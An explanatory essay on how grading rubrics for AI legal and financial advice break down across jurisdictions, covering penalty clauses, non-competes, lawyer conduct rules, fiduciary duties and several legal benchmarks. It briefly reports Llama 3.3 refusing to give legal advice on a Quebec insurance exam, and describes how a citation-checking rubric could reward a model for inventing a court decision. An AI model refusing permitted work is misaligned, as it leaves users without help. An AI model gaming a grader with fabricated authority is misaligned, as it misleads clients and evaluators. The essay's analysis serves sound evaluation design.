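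**Germany.** Section 343 of the Civil Code lets a court reduce a disproportionately high penalty to a reasonable amount if the debtor asks, considering all the creditor's legitimate interests, not only financial ones. The debtor loses this right by paying. Section 348 of the Commercial Code rules out this reduction if a merchant promised the penalty in the course of business, and any limited company counts as a merchant. Most suppliers would therefore owe 100,000 under an individually negotiated clause, except in extreme cases where the general duty of good faith limits the claim. If the clause came from the buyer's standard terms, a court may strike it out as unfair, and the buyer could then recover only its proven loss.

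In France, Article 1231-5 of the Civil Code lets a court reduce a "manifestly excessive" penalty even if neither party asks, and the parties cannot exclude this power. French courts compare the penalty with the loss actually suffered and do not reduce it below that loss. A penalty of ten times the loss is an obvious candidate for reduction, but the judge may choose to leave it unchanged.

The table gives the likely results for a clause that the parties negotiated individually.

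| | Parties expected a loss near 100,000 | Parties expected a loss near 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| United States | Usually 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Germany, supplier is a merchant | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Germany, supplier is not a merchant | Up to 100,000, as the court finds reasonable | Up to 100,000, probably much less |
| France | Between 10,000 and 100,000 | Between 10,000 and 100,000, probably nearer the lower figure |

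A German adviser would first ask whether the buyer reserved its right to the penalty when it accepted the late goods, since section 341 of the Civil Code otherwise bars the claim. A French adviser would first ask whether the buyer had sent formal notice to perform. English law has no general equivalent of either requirement.

Suppose a lawyer in each of the four countries writes a rubric for the supplier's question. Each rubric has one local criterion worth ten points, and all four share a portable criterion worth five points, "asks whether the buyer caused any of the delay".

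The model's answer is based on English law. According to this answer, the clause is unenforceable if 100,000 was out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest when the parties signed. The buyer could then recover only its proven loss. Otherwise, the supplier owes the full 100,000 because a court cannot reduce the sum. The answer also includes the question of whether the buyer caused any of the delay.

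| Rubric | Local criterion | Met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The clause fails if the sum was out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest at signing | Yes | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| American | The clause stands only if the sum is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proof | No | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| German | A court may reduce the sum if the supplier asks, unless the supplier promised it as a merchant | No | 5/15 = 0.33 |
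| French | A court may reduce a manifestly excessive sum even if nobody asks | No | 5/15 = 0.33 |

The three low scores are equal, but some of the errors behind them are more serious than others. The American failure is partly a matter of wording. A lenient judge model might accept the English test as close enough, and an American supplier who relied on it would often reach the right figure. A French supplier would read that no court can reduce the sum, which is false, and might pay 100,000 without contesting it. If the French lawyer added a criterion worth −8 for that statement, the score would fall to (5 − 8)/15 = −0.20.

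The German result depends on a fact that the question leaves out. If the party is a merchant, an English-law answer that it owes 100,000 would give the correct figure, but its reasoning would be wrong.

### Losing points on form

The English answer loses points abroad because it applies the wrong law. A rubric can also penalize an answer that presents the right law in an unfamiliar form.

Suppose a French lawyer answers the supplier by citing Article 1231-5, comparing 100,000 with 10,000, and predicting a reduction. The rubric's author knows the French rule but trained in a common-law country. The first two criteria below concern substance, and the last two reflect that training.

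| Criterion | Points | French answer |
|---|---|---|
| States that a court may reduce a manifestly excessive penalty | +10 | Met |
| Applies the rule to the two figures | +5 | Met |
| Cites at least one court decision | +5 | Not met |
| Compares the facts with those of a decided case | +5 | Not met |

The score is 15/25 = 0.60. Citing case law would have improved the answer a little, because the rule that a court may not award less than the actual loss comes from court decisions, not the article. But the code already answers the supplier's main question, and a French lawyer could reasonably rely on the code alone.

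Training on this rubric could do more harm than the low score suggests. If the judge model checked only for a citation, an answer that added an invented decision and claimed its facts were similar would score 1.00. The advantage formula would then make such answers more likely. The criteria would also teach a model to present French law as if it were based on precedent.

The bias can also favor civil law. The grading instructions for *LEXam* call for precise citations of statutes, down to the paragraph where there is one, but do not require a model to repeat citations of books or articles. This is reasonable for Swiss exams, but on a question about penalties in English contract law, the same instructions would call for a statutory provision even though the rule comes almost entirely from cases.

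Even spelling can affect a model's score. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), which tests models on court decisions from several European countries, corrects a scoring error in an earlier version of the benchmark. The scoring program expected Czech labels without accents, so it marked *usnesení*, the correct Czech word for a procedural ruling, as wrong. Scores on that task ranged from 0.3% to 74.8% before the fix and from 69.8% to 93.1% after it, for the same models. Ovcharov has withdrawn the earlier conclusion that models could not understand the Czech labels without examples.

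### Whether the divide is overdrawn

Many comparative lawyers would object that the contrast so far is too neat. Common-law countries legislate heavily. For example, the rules on selling goods come from the UCC in most of the United States and from the Sale of Goods Act 1979 in England. Civil-law courts follow precedent in practice. A German trial judge who ignores the Federal Court of Justice can expect to be reversed, and a federal statute makes the Constitutional Court's decisions binding on all other courts. The French article on good faith in negotiations dates from 2016 and largely codified what the courts had already decided. Scotland, South Africa, Louisiana and Quebec mix the two traditions.

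Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz argue in *An Introduction to Comparative Law* that comparative lawyers should start from a practical problem and examine how each system solves it, whatever doctrine it uses. They also recommend presuming that developed systems will reach similar practical results, at least in areas such as contract that depend less on moral or political views. This approach is known as functional equivalence.

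An uncle who promises his niece 5,000 over dinner is not bound in either England or Germany. In England, the informal promise fails for lack of consideration, though he could make it binding by signing a deed. German law has no doctrine of consideration, but section 518 of the Civil Code requires a notary to record a promise to make a gift. The two systems also reach the same result in the penalty example if a German court strikes an unfair penalty out of a buyer's standard terms. The buyer can then recover only its proven loss, as in England under *Makdessi*.

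Some benchmarks already use this method. For example, Yang and colleagues matched their 55 legal issues across China, California and Germany by function rather than by doctrine.

Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, rejects the premise in a 1996 article, "European Legal Systems Are Not Converging". He argues that rules are only the surface of a legal system, and that beneath them is a way of thinking that lawyers acquire through training and history. Common-law lawyers reason from the facts of particular disputes, while civil lawyers look for where a dispute fits in a rational system of rules. Two countries could enact the same text and still not have the same law, because their lawyers would read it differently. In Legrand's view, someone who presumes that legal systems are similar will tend to find similarities and overlook differences.

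The penalty clause gives Legrand some support. An English court will either enforce the clause or refuse to, because it regards setting a new figure as rewriting the contract. A French court sets a new figure without being asked. This difference reflects different views of what judges are for, which a summary such as "both systems control excessive penalties" would omit. Legrand's broader claim is harder to assess because it concerns how lawyers think, and a rubric measures only what they write. The claim also does not explain why Germany and France, which share the civil-law tradition, disagree about whether a company can avoid paying the full 100,000.

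Several differences remain despite the objection, mostly in specific rules. The supplier may owe 10,000 in one country and 100,000 in another on identical facts. What a competent adviser would do next also depends on whether the court can reduce the sum, whether the supplier has to ask for a reduction, whether the buyer had to give notice or reserve its rights, and how free the parties are to walk away from negotiations. Differences in written style matter less, since IRAC and the expert-opinion style largely organize the same reasoning. Differences in authority matter more than style but less than the specific rules. Both families use statutes and cases, but a lawyer still has to know which source can settle a disputed point.

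When rules in different jurisdictions serve the same function, rubric writers can reuse the question but not the answer, as with limitation periods. Labeling a rubric "civil law" would not settle the answer either, because when the supplier is a company, the French result can be closer to the English one than to the German one.

### How models perform on civil-law tasks

Models trained largely on English text may do worse at civil-law reasoning. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), Ovcharov's benchmark of Ukrainian court decisions, argues that Ukraine's codified law requires reasoning patterns that English benchmarks do not capture. This is plausible, but the benchmark's tasks are mostly classification and extraction, such as naming the type of case or listing the provisions a court cited, and none requires a model to write a legal argument.

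*LEXam* contains 7,537 questions from 340 Zurich exams set between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 2,841 are open questions with model answers by professors. Three language models grade each open answer against the professor's, and the lowest score counts. Fan and colleagues compared this method with three legal experts on 50 answers. They found that, for each expert, the method agreed with the other two more closely than that expert did. Among 35 models, nearly all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 scored highest at 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.4.

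Scores were lower on Swiss law than on international law or general subjects such as legal history, and lower in German than in English. The two gaps are almost impossible to separate because only 9 of the 1,596 Swiss-law questions in the open-question test set are in English. A model could do badly on the Swiss-law questions because it knows little Swiss law, because its German is weaker, or because courses on domestic law ask harder questions. Fan and colleagues suspect that both language and legal reasoning play a part. They did not translate the questions because doing so might have changed their legal meaning.

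*LEXam* also offers little basis for comparing the two families. It has some common-law material, including 87 open test questions from a course on US business law, but groups it under "international" with subjects such as human rights and arbitration. Fan and colleagues leave a comparison between common-law and civil-law questions to future work.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* tests nine models on the same kinds of task in five civil-law countries (France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania). Ovcharov excluded the United States and the United Kingdom because their court records lack the structured labels that the benchmark uses as answers. The results therefore only show differences within the civil-law family, and many of those differences have little to do with legal reasoning.

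The main problem is that many decisions contain the answer. A Dutch document may carry the heading *Conclusie*, which is the label the model has to give. A simple keyword search got 96% on that task, where always guessing the more common label would get 50%. Ovcharov then hid the label names and asked the models again. Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at about 100%. Eight of the nine models lost accuracy significantly on most of the six tasks of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 never lost more than 4.2 points on any of them.

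Predicting outcomes from the facts of French cases was much harder, with a best score of 44.2% across seven possible outcomes, against 32% for always guessing the most common one. Of those decisions, 93% come from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not retry the facts. Predicting its decisions from the facts alone is a different task from predicting a trial verdict, so the low score is weak evidence about whether French law is harder for models than, say, Polish law.

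Similarity between languages was also a poor predictor of how well examples transfer between countries. When Ovcharov gave models three Ukrainian examples instead of three local ones, accuracy at identifying the type of court fell by 13.8 points in Poland but only 2.0 in France, although Polish is much closer to Ukrainian. This may be because the French court categories match Ukraine's fairly well and the six Polish ones do not. Ovcharov treats this explanation as tentative because the study covers only five countries and two tasks.

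## State and provincial rules within one country

The answer to a legal question about the United States can differ across the 50 states. The Constitution gives the federal government a limited list of powers, and the states make most of the law on contracts, wills, divorce, land, tenancy and insurance and define most crimes. Federal law governs bankruptcy, patents and immigration. Employment, tax and securities fall under both federal and state law, and some states add their own duties for brokers to the federal ones. PRBench's count of 47 American jurisdictions reflects this division. Knowing the relevant state may still not settle which law governs, because federal law may override the state's or the facts may involve two states with conflicting laws.

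### When federal law overrides state law

Under the U.S. Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress sometimes writes preemption into a statute. Courts also find it when nobody could comply with both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or when federal regulation leaves no room for state law.

Federal preemption can make a correct statement of state law wrong for the client. In Washington State, divorce automatically cancels a spouse's designation as beneficiary of a life insurance policy. David Egelhoff, a Boeing employee, died soon after his divorce without having changed his beneficiary forms. In *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, preempted Washington's rule for his pension and workplace life insurance, so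 the benefits went to his ex-wife. The criterion "states that divorce cancels the ex-wife's designation" is therefore right in Washington for a policy the client bought privately, but wrong for one that came with the job. The criterion "tells the client to update beneficiary forms after a divorce" is right for both kinds of policy.

Federal law often sets only a minimum, which states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. Florida's rose to $14 in September 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the state's constitution scheduled a rise to $15 a year later. An employer in Orlando has to pay the higher state rate. A rubric that gives points for "$7.25" therefore rewards an answer that is correct for the federal minimum but wrong for most Florida workers.

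### A non-compete clause between California and Florida

Each state has its own choice-of-law rules, which courts use to decide which state's law applies when two conflict. Suppose a product manager lives in San Diego and has always worked from home there for a software firm in Tampa. Her contract has a Florida choice-of-law clause and bars her from joining a competitor for two years after she leaves. A rival firm in Los Angeles offers her a job, and she asks an AI model whether she can take it.

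A federal rule nearly settled her question. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a ban on almost all non-competes. Ferguson (2025), who had opposed the rule, described it in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* as preempting the laws of all fifty states. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, and in September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the ban from the Code of Federal Regulations on February 12, 2026. A rubric written in the spring of 2024 might have given points for mentioning the ban, which would now reward an error. The FTC still brings cases against particular employers, so telling her that federal law no longer restricts non-competes would also be wrong.

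Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. Section 16600.1, in force since 2024, makes it unlawful to put such a clause in an employment contract. A third section, from the same year, extends the ban beyond the state's borders. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void non-compete is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", and an employee can sue an employer that tries to enforce one.

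Florida moved in the opposite direction in 2025 with the CHOICE Act. It applies to employees whose salary is more than twice the average wage in the relevant Florida county, which for this employee is where the firm has its main office. Under the Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2025), a qualifying non-compete may last up to four years, and salary excludes bonuses and commissions. *How Florida's CHOICE Act Reshaped Non-Compete Enforcement* (2026), by the Florida law firm Jimerson Birr, warns that a salesperson with a base of $95,000 and a target of $180,000 may therefore fall outside the Act.

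If she is covered, the Florida Senate's *Covered noncompete agreements* (2025) requires the firm to have given her the agreement at least seven days before its offer expired and told her in writing that she could consult a lawyer. She must have acknowledged in writing that the job would give her confidential information or customer relationships. If the agreement meets the Act's conditions and the firm applies to a court, the judge must issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that bars her from working for anyone else. She can have it lifted only on narrow grounds, such as by showing with clear and convincing evidence that the new work is not similar and that she will not use the firm's confidential information or customer relationships.

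If the agreement does not meet a condition, an older Florida statute applies. The firm must then prove that it has a legitimate business interest and that the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect that interest.

(Even the Act's starting date could trip up a rubric. Law firms generally give July 1, 2025. The note to the official text gives that date too, but adds a constitutional effective date of August 15, because the bill became law without the governor's signature on July 3.)

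The table assumes that the employee and her agreement meet the Act's conditions.

| Criterion | If Florida law applies | If California law applies |
|---|---|---|
| States that the non-compete is void | Wrong | Right |
| States that a court must issue an injunction if the firm asks | Right | Wrong |
| Asks for her salary without bonuses or commissions | Right | Irrelevant |
| Asks how long she had to consider the agreement | Right | Irrelevant |
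| Warns that the statute may make her pay the firm's legal fees if she loses | Right | Wrong, because section 16600.5 awards fees only to employees |
| Asks whether she has kept any of the firm's confidential files | Right | Right |

### Which state's law applies

Both statutes cover her contract. California's applies to non-competes no matter where they were signed. Florida's applies to any qualifying agreement between a covered employee and a Florida-based employer that expressly chooses Florida law, and by its terms it overrides conflicting laws. Neither state can make the other's courts follow its statute, so the result may depend on where someone sues.

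She would probably win in a California court. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 925* allows an employee who mainly lives and works in California to cancel a contract term that would deprive her of California law's protection in a dispute arising there. The court must then hear the case and apply California law. She loses this right if her own lawyer negotiated the choice of law or court. Florida's Act requires the firm to tell her she can consult a lawyer, but if she does and the lawyer negotiates that term, she gives up one of her best defenses in California. She could still rely on section 16600.5, but the firm would have a better argument for Florida law.

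A Florida state court's ruling is harder to predict. The Act's text favors the firm, but Jimerson Birr found no reported Florida decision interpreting it as of August 2026. Federal judges in Florida have sometimes been receptive to California's policy. In an order available from Justia, one judge was persuaded, as a threshold matter, that there might be a strong public policy reason to apply California law to a contract with similar restrictions. Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) treats an earlier appeals decision as a reason for federal courts in the region not to stop people from working in states that reject non-competes. Neither source establishes how a state judge would rule under the new Act.

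Sanders (2026), in *51 Imperfect Solutions To Noncompete Law*, describes a Massachusetts test, which many states use in some form, for setting aside the law chosen in a contract. A court does so only if applying the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of another state, that state has a materially greater interest in the dispute, and its law would have applied if the contract had not chosen one.

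Michael Hermalyn failed this test in 2024. He had signed a contract under Massachusetts law with the betting company DraftKings, then moved to California to work for a rival. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction because California's interest was not materially greater than Massachusetts's. In an earlier case, *Oxford Global Resources v. Hernandez*, the highest court in Massachusetts had applied California law despite a similar clause. WilmerHale's *Beating the Odds* (2024) points out that the employee in that case had lived in California at all relevant times. The product manager in San Diego is in much the same position, which helps her argument but does not guarantee success. In 2025 a federal court in New York applied New York law to four employees based in Oregon, whose contracts restricted them from taking clients.

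Her position is probably strong in California and uncertain in Florida. Fisher Phillips' *Florida Clinches Spot as Most Enforcement-Friendly State for Non-Competes* suggests that the outcome of conflicts like this one may depend on where the first suit is filed. A good adviser would tell her this before she resigns and ask whether the contract also names a court.

A rubric can cover both states' laws without testing whether an answer explains how a court would choose between them. Suppose it gives ten points for stating California's rule and ten for stating Florida's. An answer that states both rules but leaves the user to guess which applies would score 1.00, the same as one that explains how a court would choose, so training would not favor the more useful answer. A third ten-point criterion fixes this: "explains that the answer may depend on which state's court hears the case, whatever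 law the contract chooses".

| What the answer contains | Score without the third criterion | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| California's rule only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Florida's rule only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both rules, with no explanation of which applies | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Both rules and the explanation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The wording of the other two criteria also matters. An answer could lose ten points under "States that the non-compete is void" for correctly saying that the clause is void under California law but may be enforceable under Florida's. The criterion should include the condition for the judge model, such as "states that the non-compete is void if California law applies".

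### The Model Rules and the states' versions

States also regulate lawyers, including who may practice. The American Bar Association's Model Rules bind lawyers only in the version a state adopts, usually through its highest court, and many states have changed important parts. TRIDENT's legal requests are based on the model text, so they don't reflect those changes.

Confidentiality rules differ seriously between states. Suppose a client tells a lawyer about a plan to injure a former business partner. Model Rule 1.6 permits the lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Florida's version requires the lawyer to do so, and also requires disclosure to prevent a client from committing any crime. California permits but does not require disclosure, and only to prevent a criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. The criterion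 "states that the lawyer may choose whether to warn the partner, citing Model Rule 1.6" would therefore reward advice that could lead a Florida lawyer to break the rules.

States also differ on referral fees. Under Model Rule 1.5, lawyers at different firms may split a client's fee only in proportion to their work or if each accepts joint responsibility for the case. California allows a lawyer to take a share for the referral alone if the lawyers have a written agreement, the client consents in writing after full disclosure, and the split does not increase the total fee. A negative criterion for "says that a lawyer may accept a fee just for referring a client" would be sound under the Model Rule but would penalize a correct answer in California.

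### Quebec's insurance exams

Canada divides its law differently from the United States. Criminal law is federal, while the provinces make most of the law on contracts and property. Quebec's private law comes from a civil code, and the other provinces follow the common law. Ontario has banned most employee non-competes since October 2021, except for top executives. Quebec permits them if they are limited in time, place and type of work, but an employer that dismisses someone without a serious reason cannot rely on the clause. If the product manager lived in Montreal, "Canadian law" would therefore be too broad a label for a rubric on her question.

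Most legal benchmarks show little about how well models know a province's rules. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) built AEPC-QA from the handbooks that Quebec's financial regulator uses to certify insurance representatives. It has 807 multiple-choice questions in French, each with four options. The 25 handbooks exist only on paper, so the questions are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

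Beauchemin and Khoury tested 51 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in two ways. In the closed-book test, models answered from memory. In the other, a search system gave the model five passages per question from a collection of Quebec insurance laws, standard contracts and regulatory guidance. Always choosing option C would have scored 28.9%.

| Model | Closed book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.1% | 78.7% |
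| o1 | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 36.3% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% | 1.0% |

Retrieval raised the scores of 26 models and lowered those of 25. The largest drops are weak evidence of whether models can use Quebec law, because the scoring counted wrongly formatted answers and refusals as failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote a long explanation when the test required a single letter, and Llama 3.3 often refused to give legal advice.

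DeepSeek-reasoner's gain also warrants some caution. Beauchemin and Khoury say it scored only 36.3% closed-book because it lacked knowledge of Quebec's civil law, which retrieval then supplied. But DeepSeek-chat, which shares its base model, scored 58.2% without retrieval. The reasoning version probably knew more than its score suggests and lost some points for another reason, perhaps the format of its answers. Retrieval still seems to have helped many models, typically by a few percentage points among the strongest.

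The benchmark is better evidence about insurance knowledge in Quebec than about the civil-law divide. Its prompt gives the model the role of an insurance agent in Quebec, so the model never has to work out which province's law applies. Some questions would also be much the same elsewhere. In the published example, a golfer hit by a ball sues a club, and the model must identify the Good Samaritan defense as the irrelevant one. A student in Ontario could probably answer that correctly without consulting the Civil Code.

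There is no matching exam from a common-law province either. Beauchemin and Khoury warn that a model trained mainly on English and American law could give Quebec users plausible advice based on doctrines that do not apply there. They therefore left specialist legal models out of the test, so their results do not show how often this happens. Comparing the same models on Quebec's and Ontario's certification exams would be a better test, especially if someone first marked the questions whose answers differ between the provinces.

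### Finding help in the right county

Sometimes even state-level information isn't specific enough. A tenant facing eviction in Los Angeles may need to know the city's rules as well as California's, and may need the address of a free clinic that takes cases from that part of the county.

EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports an evaluation of this kind of help. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, and NextLadder Ventures, which funds technology for low-income Americans, developed 504 scenarios with legal-aid experts. They used 252 for the published results and kept the rest private. The scenarios involve state law in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and an automated evaluator scored the conversations against rubrics written by experts.

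The 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing users to a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help center. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.4%, but its leads over Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Wonder Full were within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the standard Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

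These models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, so gaps in their knowledge can't fully explain the low referral scores. They may have defaulted to an answer that works anywhere in the country. For 21 of the 23 models, at least 70% of final responses included a national legal directory. Vals AI's experts considered this less useful than a local referral because the user still has to work out which listed program serves their area. A rubric that accepted any genuine source of legal help would give the directory full marks, so training on it would not reward a model for finding out which county the user lives in.

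## Fiduciary, best-interest and suitability duties in financial advice

A best-interest duty goes further than suitability because the adviser must also weigh cost and alternatives and have good reason to think that the recommendation serves the client well. A fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship and may continue after the recommendation. These labels are a poor guide to the details, which vary by jurisdiction. A stockbroker in Boston owes customers more than one in Providence does, because Massachusetts has added its own duty of loyalty to the federal one. The differences between countries are larger. The American "best interest" rule for brokers permits commissions, while Australian law, which has a "best interests" duty, bans most commissions on investments.

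### What each duty requires

In the United States, investment advisers, who charge for advice on securities, are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act does not define their fiduciary duty, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, interprets it in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). Under this interpretation, advisers must give advice in the client's best interest and "not subordinate" that interest to their own. The draft interpretation required them to put the client's interest "first", but the SEC changed the wording after an industry group objected that this was a different requirement.

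Under the duty, cost is one factor among many. An adviser may recommend an expensive private equity fund to an experienced client who can tolerate the risk, if it suits the client's portfolio. An adviser who picks the cheapest product without considering anything else would breach the duty. The adviser must also eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them in enough detail for the client to give informed consent. Telling a client that the firm "may" have a conflict is not enough if it already has one. Even full disclosure and consent do not excuse advice that is bad for the client.

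American brokers, who earn money mainly from transactions, follow Regulation Best Interest when they advise retail customers. The duty in eCFR's *Regulation best interest* applies when a broker makes a recommendation, not throughout the relationship. According to Willkie's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest* (2019), brokers must always consider costs and the reasonably available alternatives their firm offers. Lincoln Financial points out that they do not have to evaluate every alternative inside or outside the firm.

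Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, is the older suitability standard. It requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile. Since 2020 it has applied only where Regulation Best Interest does not, for example when a broker advises a company or a charity. FINRA has long read the rule to forbid brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's, so it is stricter than the word "suitable" implies.

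Massachusetts also changed its rules for brokers in 2020. Brokers there must make recommendations without regard to anyone's interest but the customer's, and must avoid conflicts where they reasonably can. Disclosing a conflict is not enough to satisfy the duty. In 2023 the state's highest court upheld the rule against a challenge from the trading app Robinhood.

Advice on retirement savings can also be subject to a federal duty under ERISA. A 2024 Labor Department rule would have applied that duty to one-time advice on moving savings out of an employer's plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). Two federal courts in Texas struck the rule down. On March 18, 2026, the US Department of Labor (2026) removed it from the regulations, restored a 1975 test for when the duty applies, and said it had no current plans to replace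 the rule.

Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* confirms that an adviser must meet all five parts of the old test to be a fiduciary. The adviser must (1) give investment advice (2) on a regular basis, (3) under a mutual understanding (4) that it will be a primary basis for the plan's decisions, and (5) tailor it to the plan's needs. One-time advice will usually fail the regular-basis requirement. In 2020 the department interpreted the test to cover some one-time advice, but FuturePlan, a retirement-plan administrator, reports that the department now considers that interpretation void too.

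In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires firms to act in clients' best interests and to check that advice is suitable. Firms must also assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. Advisers who call themselves independent may not keep commissions from product providers. Other advisers may keep them if they disclose the payment and it improves the service to the client. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to tighten that test. Member states can go further, and the Netherlands bans these commissions altogether.

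The United Kingdom kept its suitability rules after leaving the EU and added the Consumer Duty in July 2023. The duty requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", which includes charging a fair price for what the customer gets. Commissions on advised retail investments have been illegal since the end of 2012.

Australian advisers must act in the client's best interests and put those interests ahead of their own. The statute also lists steps that prove compliance if an adviser takes them all. Critics blamed this list for long and expensive paperwork, and the government promised in 2023 to remove it. The first reform act, in 2024, dealt mainly with fees and disclosure and left the list in place.

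| Duty | Cost | Conflicts | Monitoring after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Investment Advisers Act | One factor among many | Eliminate, or disclose and get informed consent | Yes in an ongoing relationship, rarely after a one-time plan |
| Regulation Best Interest (US brokers, retail customers) | Consider it, along with alternatives the firm offers | Disclose all, reduce some, end sales contests for specific products | Only if the broker agrees to it |
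| FINRA Rule 2111 (US brokers, other customers) | Part of judging fit | Do not put the broker's interest ahead | Generally none |
| ERISA, if all five parts apply | Pay only reasonable fees | No profit from one's own advice without an exemption | Depends on the adviser's role |
| Massachusetts rule for brokers | Look into it before recommending | Avoid, eliminate or reduce; disclosure is not enough | Only if the broker agrees to it or controls the account |
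| MiFID II (EU) | Consider cheaper equivalents | Independent advisers may not keep commissions | Only if the firm offers periodic reviews |
| UK suitability rules and Consumer Duty | Price must be fair value | No commissions on advised retail investments | Firm tracks customers' outcomes; individual reviews depend on the service |
| Australian best-interests duty | Investigate suitable products | Client's interest has priority; most investment commissions banned | Depends on the agreement |

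### Moving a client into the firm's own fund

An adviser recommends that a client move 200,000 in retirement savings into a fund that the adviser's firm runs. The fund suits the client's risk tolerance but costs 0.8 percentage points a year more than an equivalent one. If the cheaper fund returns 5% a year after charges, the firm's fund returns 4.2%. After 20 years the client has:

200,000 × 1.05²⁰ = 530,660 in the cheaper fund

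200,000 × 1.042²⁰ = 455,391 in the firm's fund

The recommendation costs the client 75,269, or about 14% of what the savings would have been worth. Multiplying the first year's extra charge of 1,600 by 20 gives only 32,000, which misses most of the loss because the charge rises with the balance and the client also loses the growth on the money paid out. The loss depends heavily on the return.

| Yearly return on the cheaper fund | Cheaper fund | Firm's fund | Difference |
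|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 361,222 | 309,064 | 52,158 |
| 5% | 530,660 | 455,391 | 75,269 |
| 7% | 773,937 | 666,071 | 107,866 |

Jurisdictions differ on whether the adviser has to show the client this arithmetic. Suppose the client's present fund is closing, so the money has to move, and only a rival firm sells the cheaper equivalent. In the answer, the adviser explains why the firm's fund fits the client's risk tolerance and 20-year horizon, discloses that the firm earns the annual charge, and shows that the fund is cheaper than the firm's other suitable funds. The adviser does not mention the rival's fund.

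The table gives one criterion that a professional could reasonably draw from each duty, although others might word it differently. (MiFID II does not cover many workplace pensions, so its two rows assume that the client holds the savings in ordinary funds.)

| Duty | Criterion | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Explains why the fund fits the client's circumstances | Yes |
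| Regulation Best Interest | Compares the cost with that of other suitable funds the firm offers | Yes |
| MiFID II, adviser not independent | Compares the fund with equivalents in the firm's own range | Yes |
| MiFID II, independent adviser | Compares funds from a range of providers | No |
| Investment Advisers Act | Explains what outweighs the extra cost | No |
| ERISA, if all five parts apply | Identifies the exemption that lets the firm profit from its own advice | No |
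| UK rules | Explains why the fund is fair value for its price | No |
| Australian duty | Explains why the firm's fund serves the client better than a comparable outside fund | No |
| Massachusetts rule | Recommends the fund the adviser would choose if the firm earned nothing from it | Impossible to tell |

If each rubric gives ten points for its own criterion and ten for disclosing that the firm earns the charge, the answer scores 20/20 = 1.00 under Regulation Best Interest and 10/20 = 0.50 under the Australian duty. Within the EU, the same answer could score 1.00 or 0.50, depending on whether the adviser claims to be independent. The failure under the Advisers Act is the most debatable, because an adviser and client can agree to limit the advice to the firm's own products.

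The Massachusetts criterion concerns the adviser's motive, but a judge model is given only the answer. A rubric writer would have to replace the criterion with something visible in the answer, such as "tells the client that a rival sells an equivalent fund for less". That is easy to grade, but it goes beyond what the rule explicitly requires.

Small changes in the facts also change the results. If the firm sold the cheaper fund too, the answer would fail under Regulation Best Interest because the adviser would have left out an alternative on the firm's own list. If the client's current fund were not closing, the EU rules would also require the firm to be able to show that the benefits of switching outweighed the costs.

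Australia's experience suggests that a strict duty does not prevent this kind of advice. In 2018 the country's financial regulator published a review of advice from five large institutions that both gave advice and sold products. Advisers had not shown compliance with the best-interests duty in 75% of the reviewed files in which they had moved clients to the institution's own retirement platform. A model trained on real advice files would therefore learn a good deal of conduct that the law forbids.

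### Whether models take the client's circumstances into account

All of these duties require advisers to know something about the client. For retail investors in the United States, the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations lists income, debts, tax status, age, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance, among other facts. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested how much models use such facts. They created 1,000 fictional clients whose characteristics varied almost independently of one another. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4) divided each client's money among 20 investment products.

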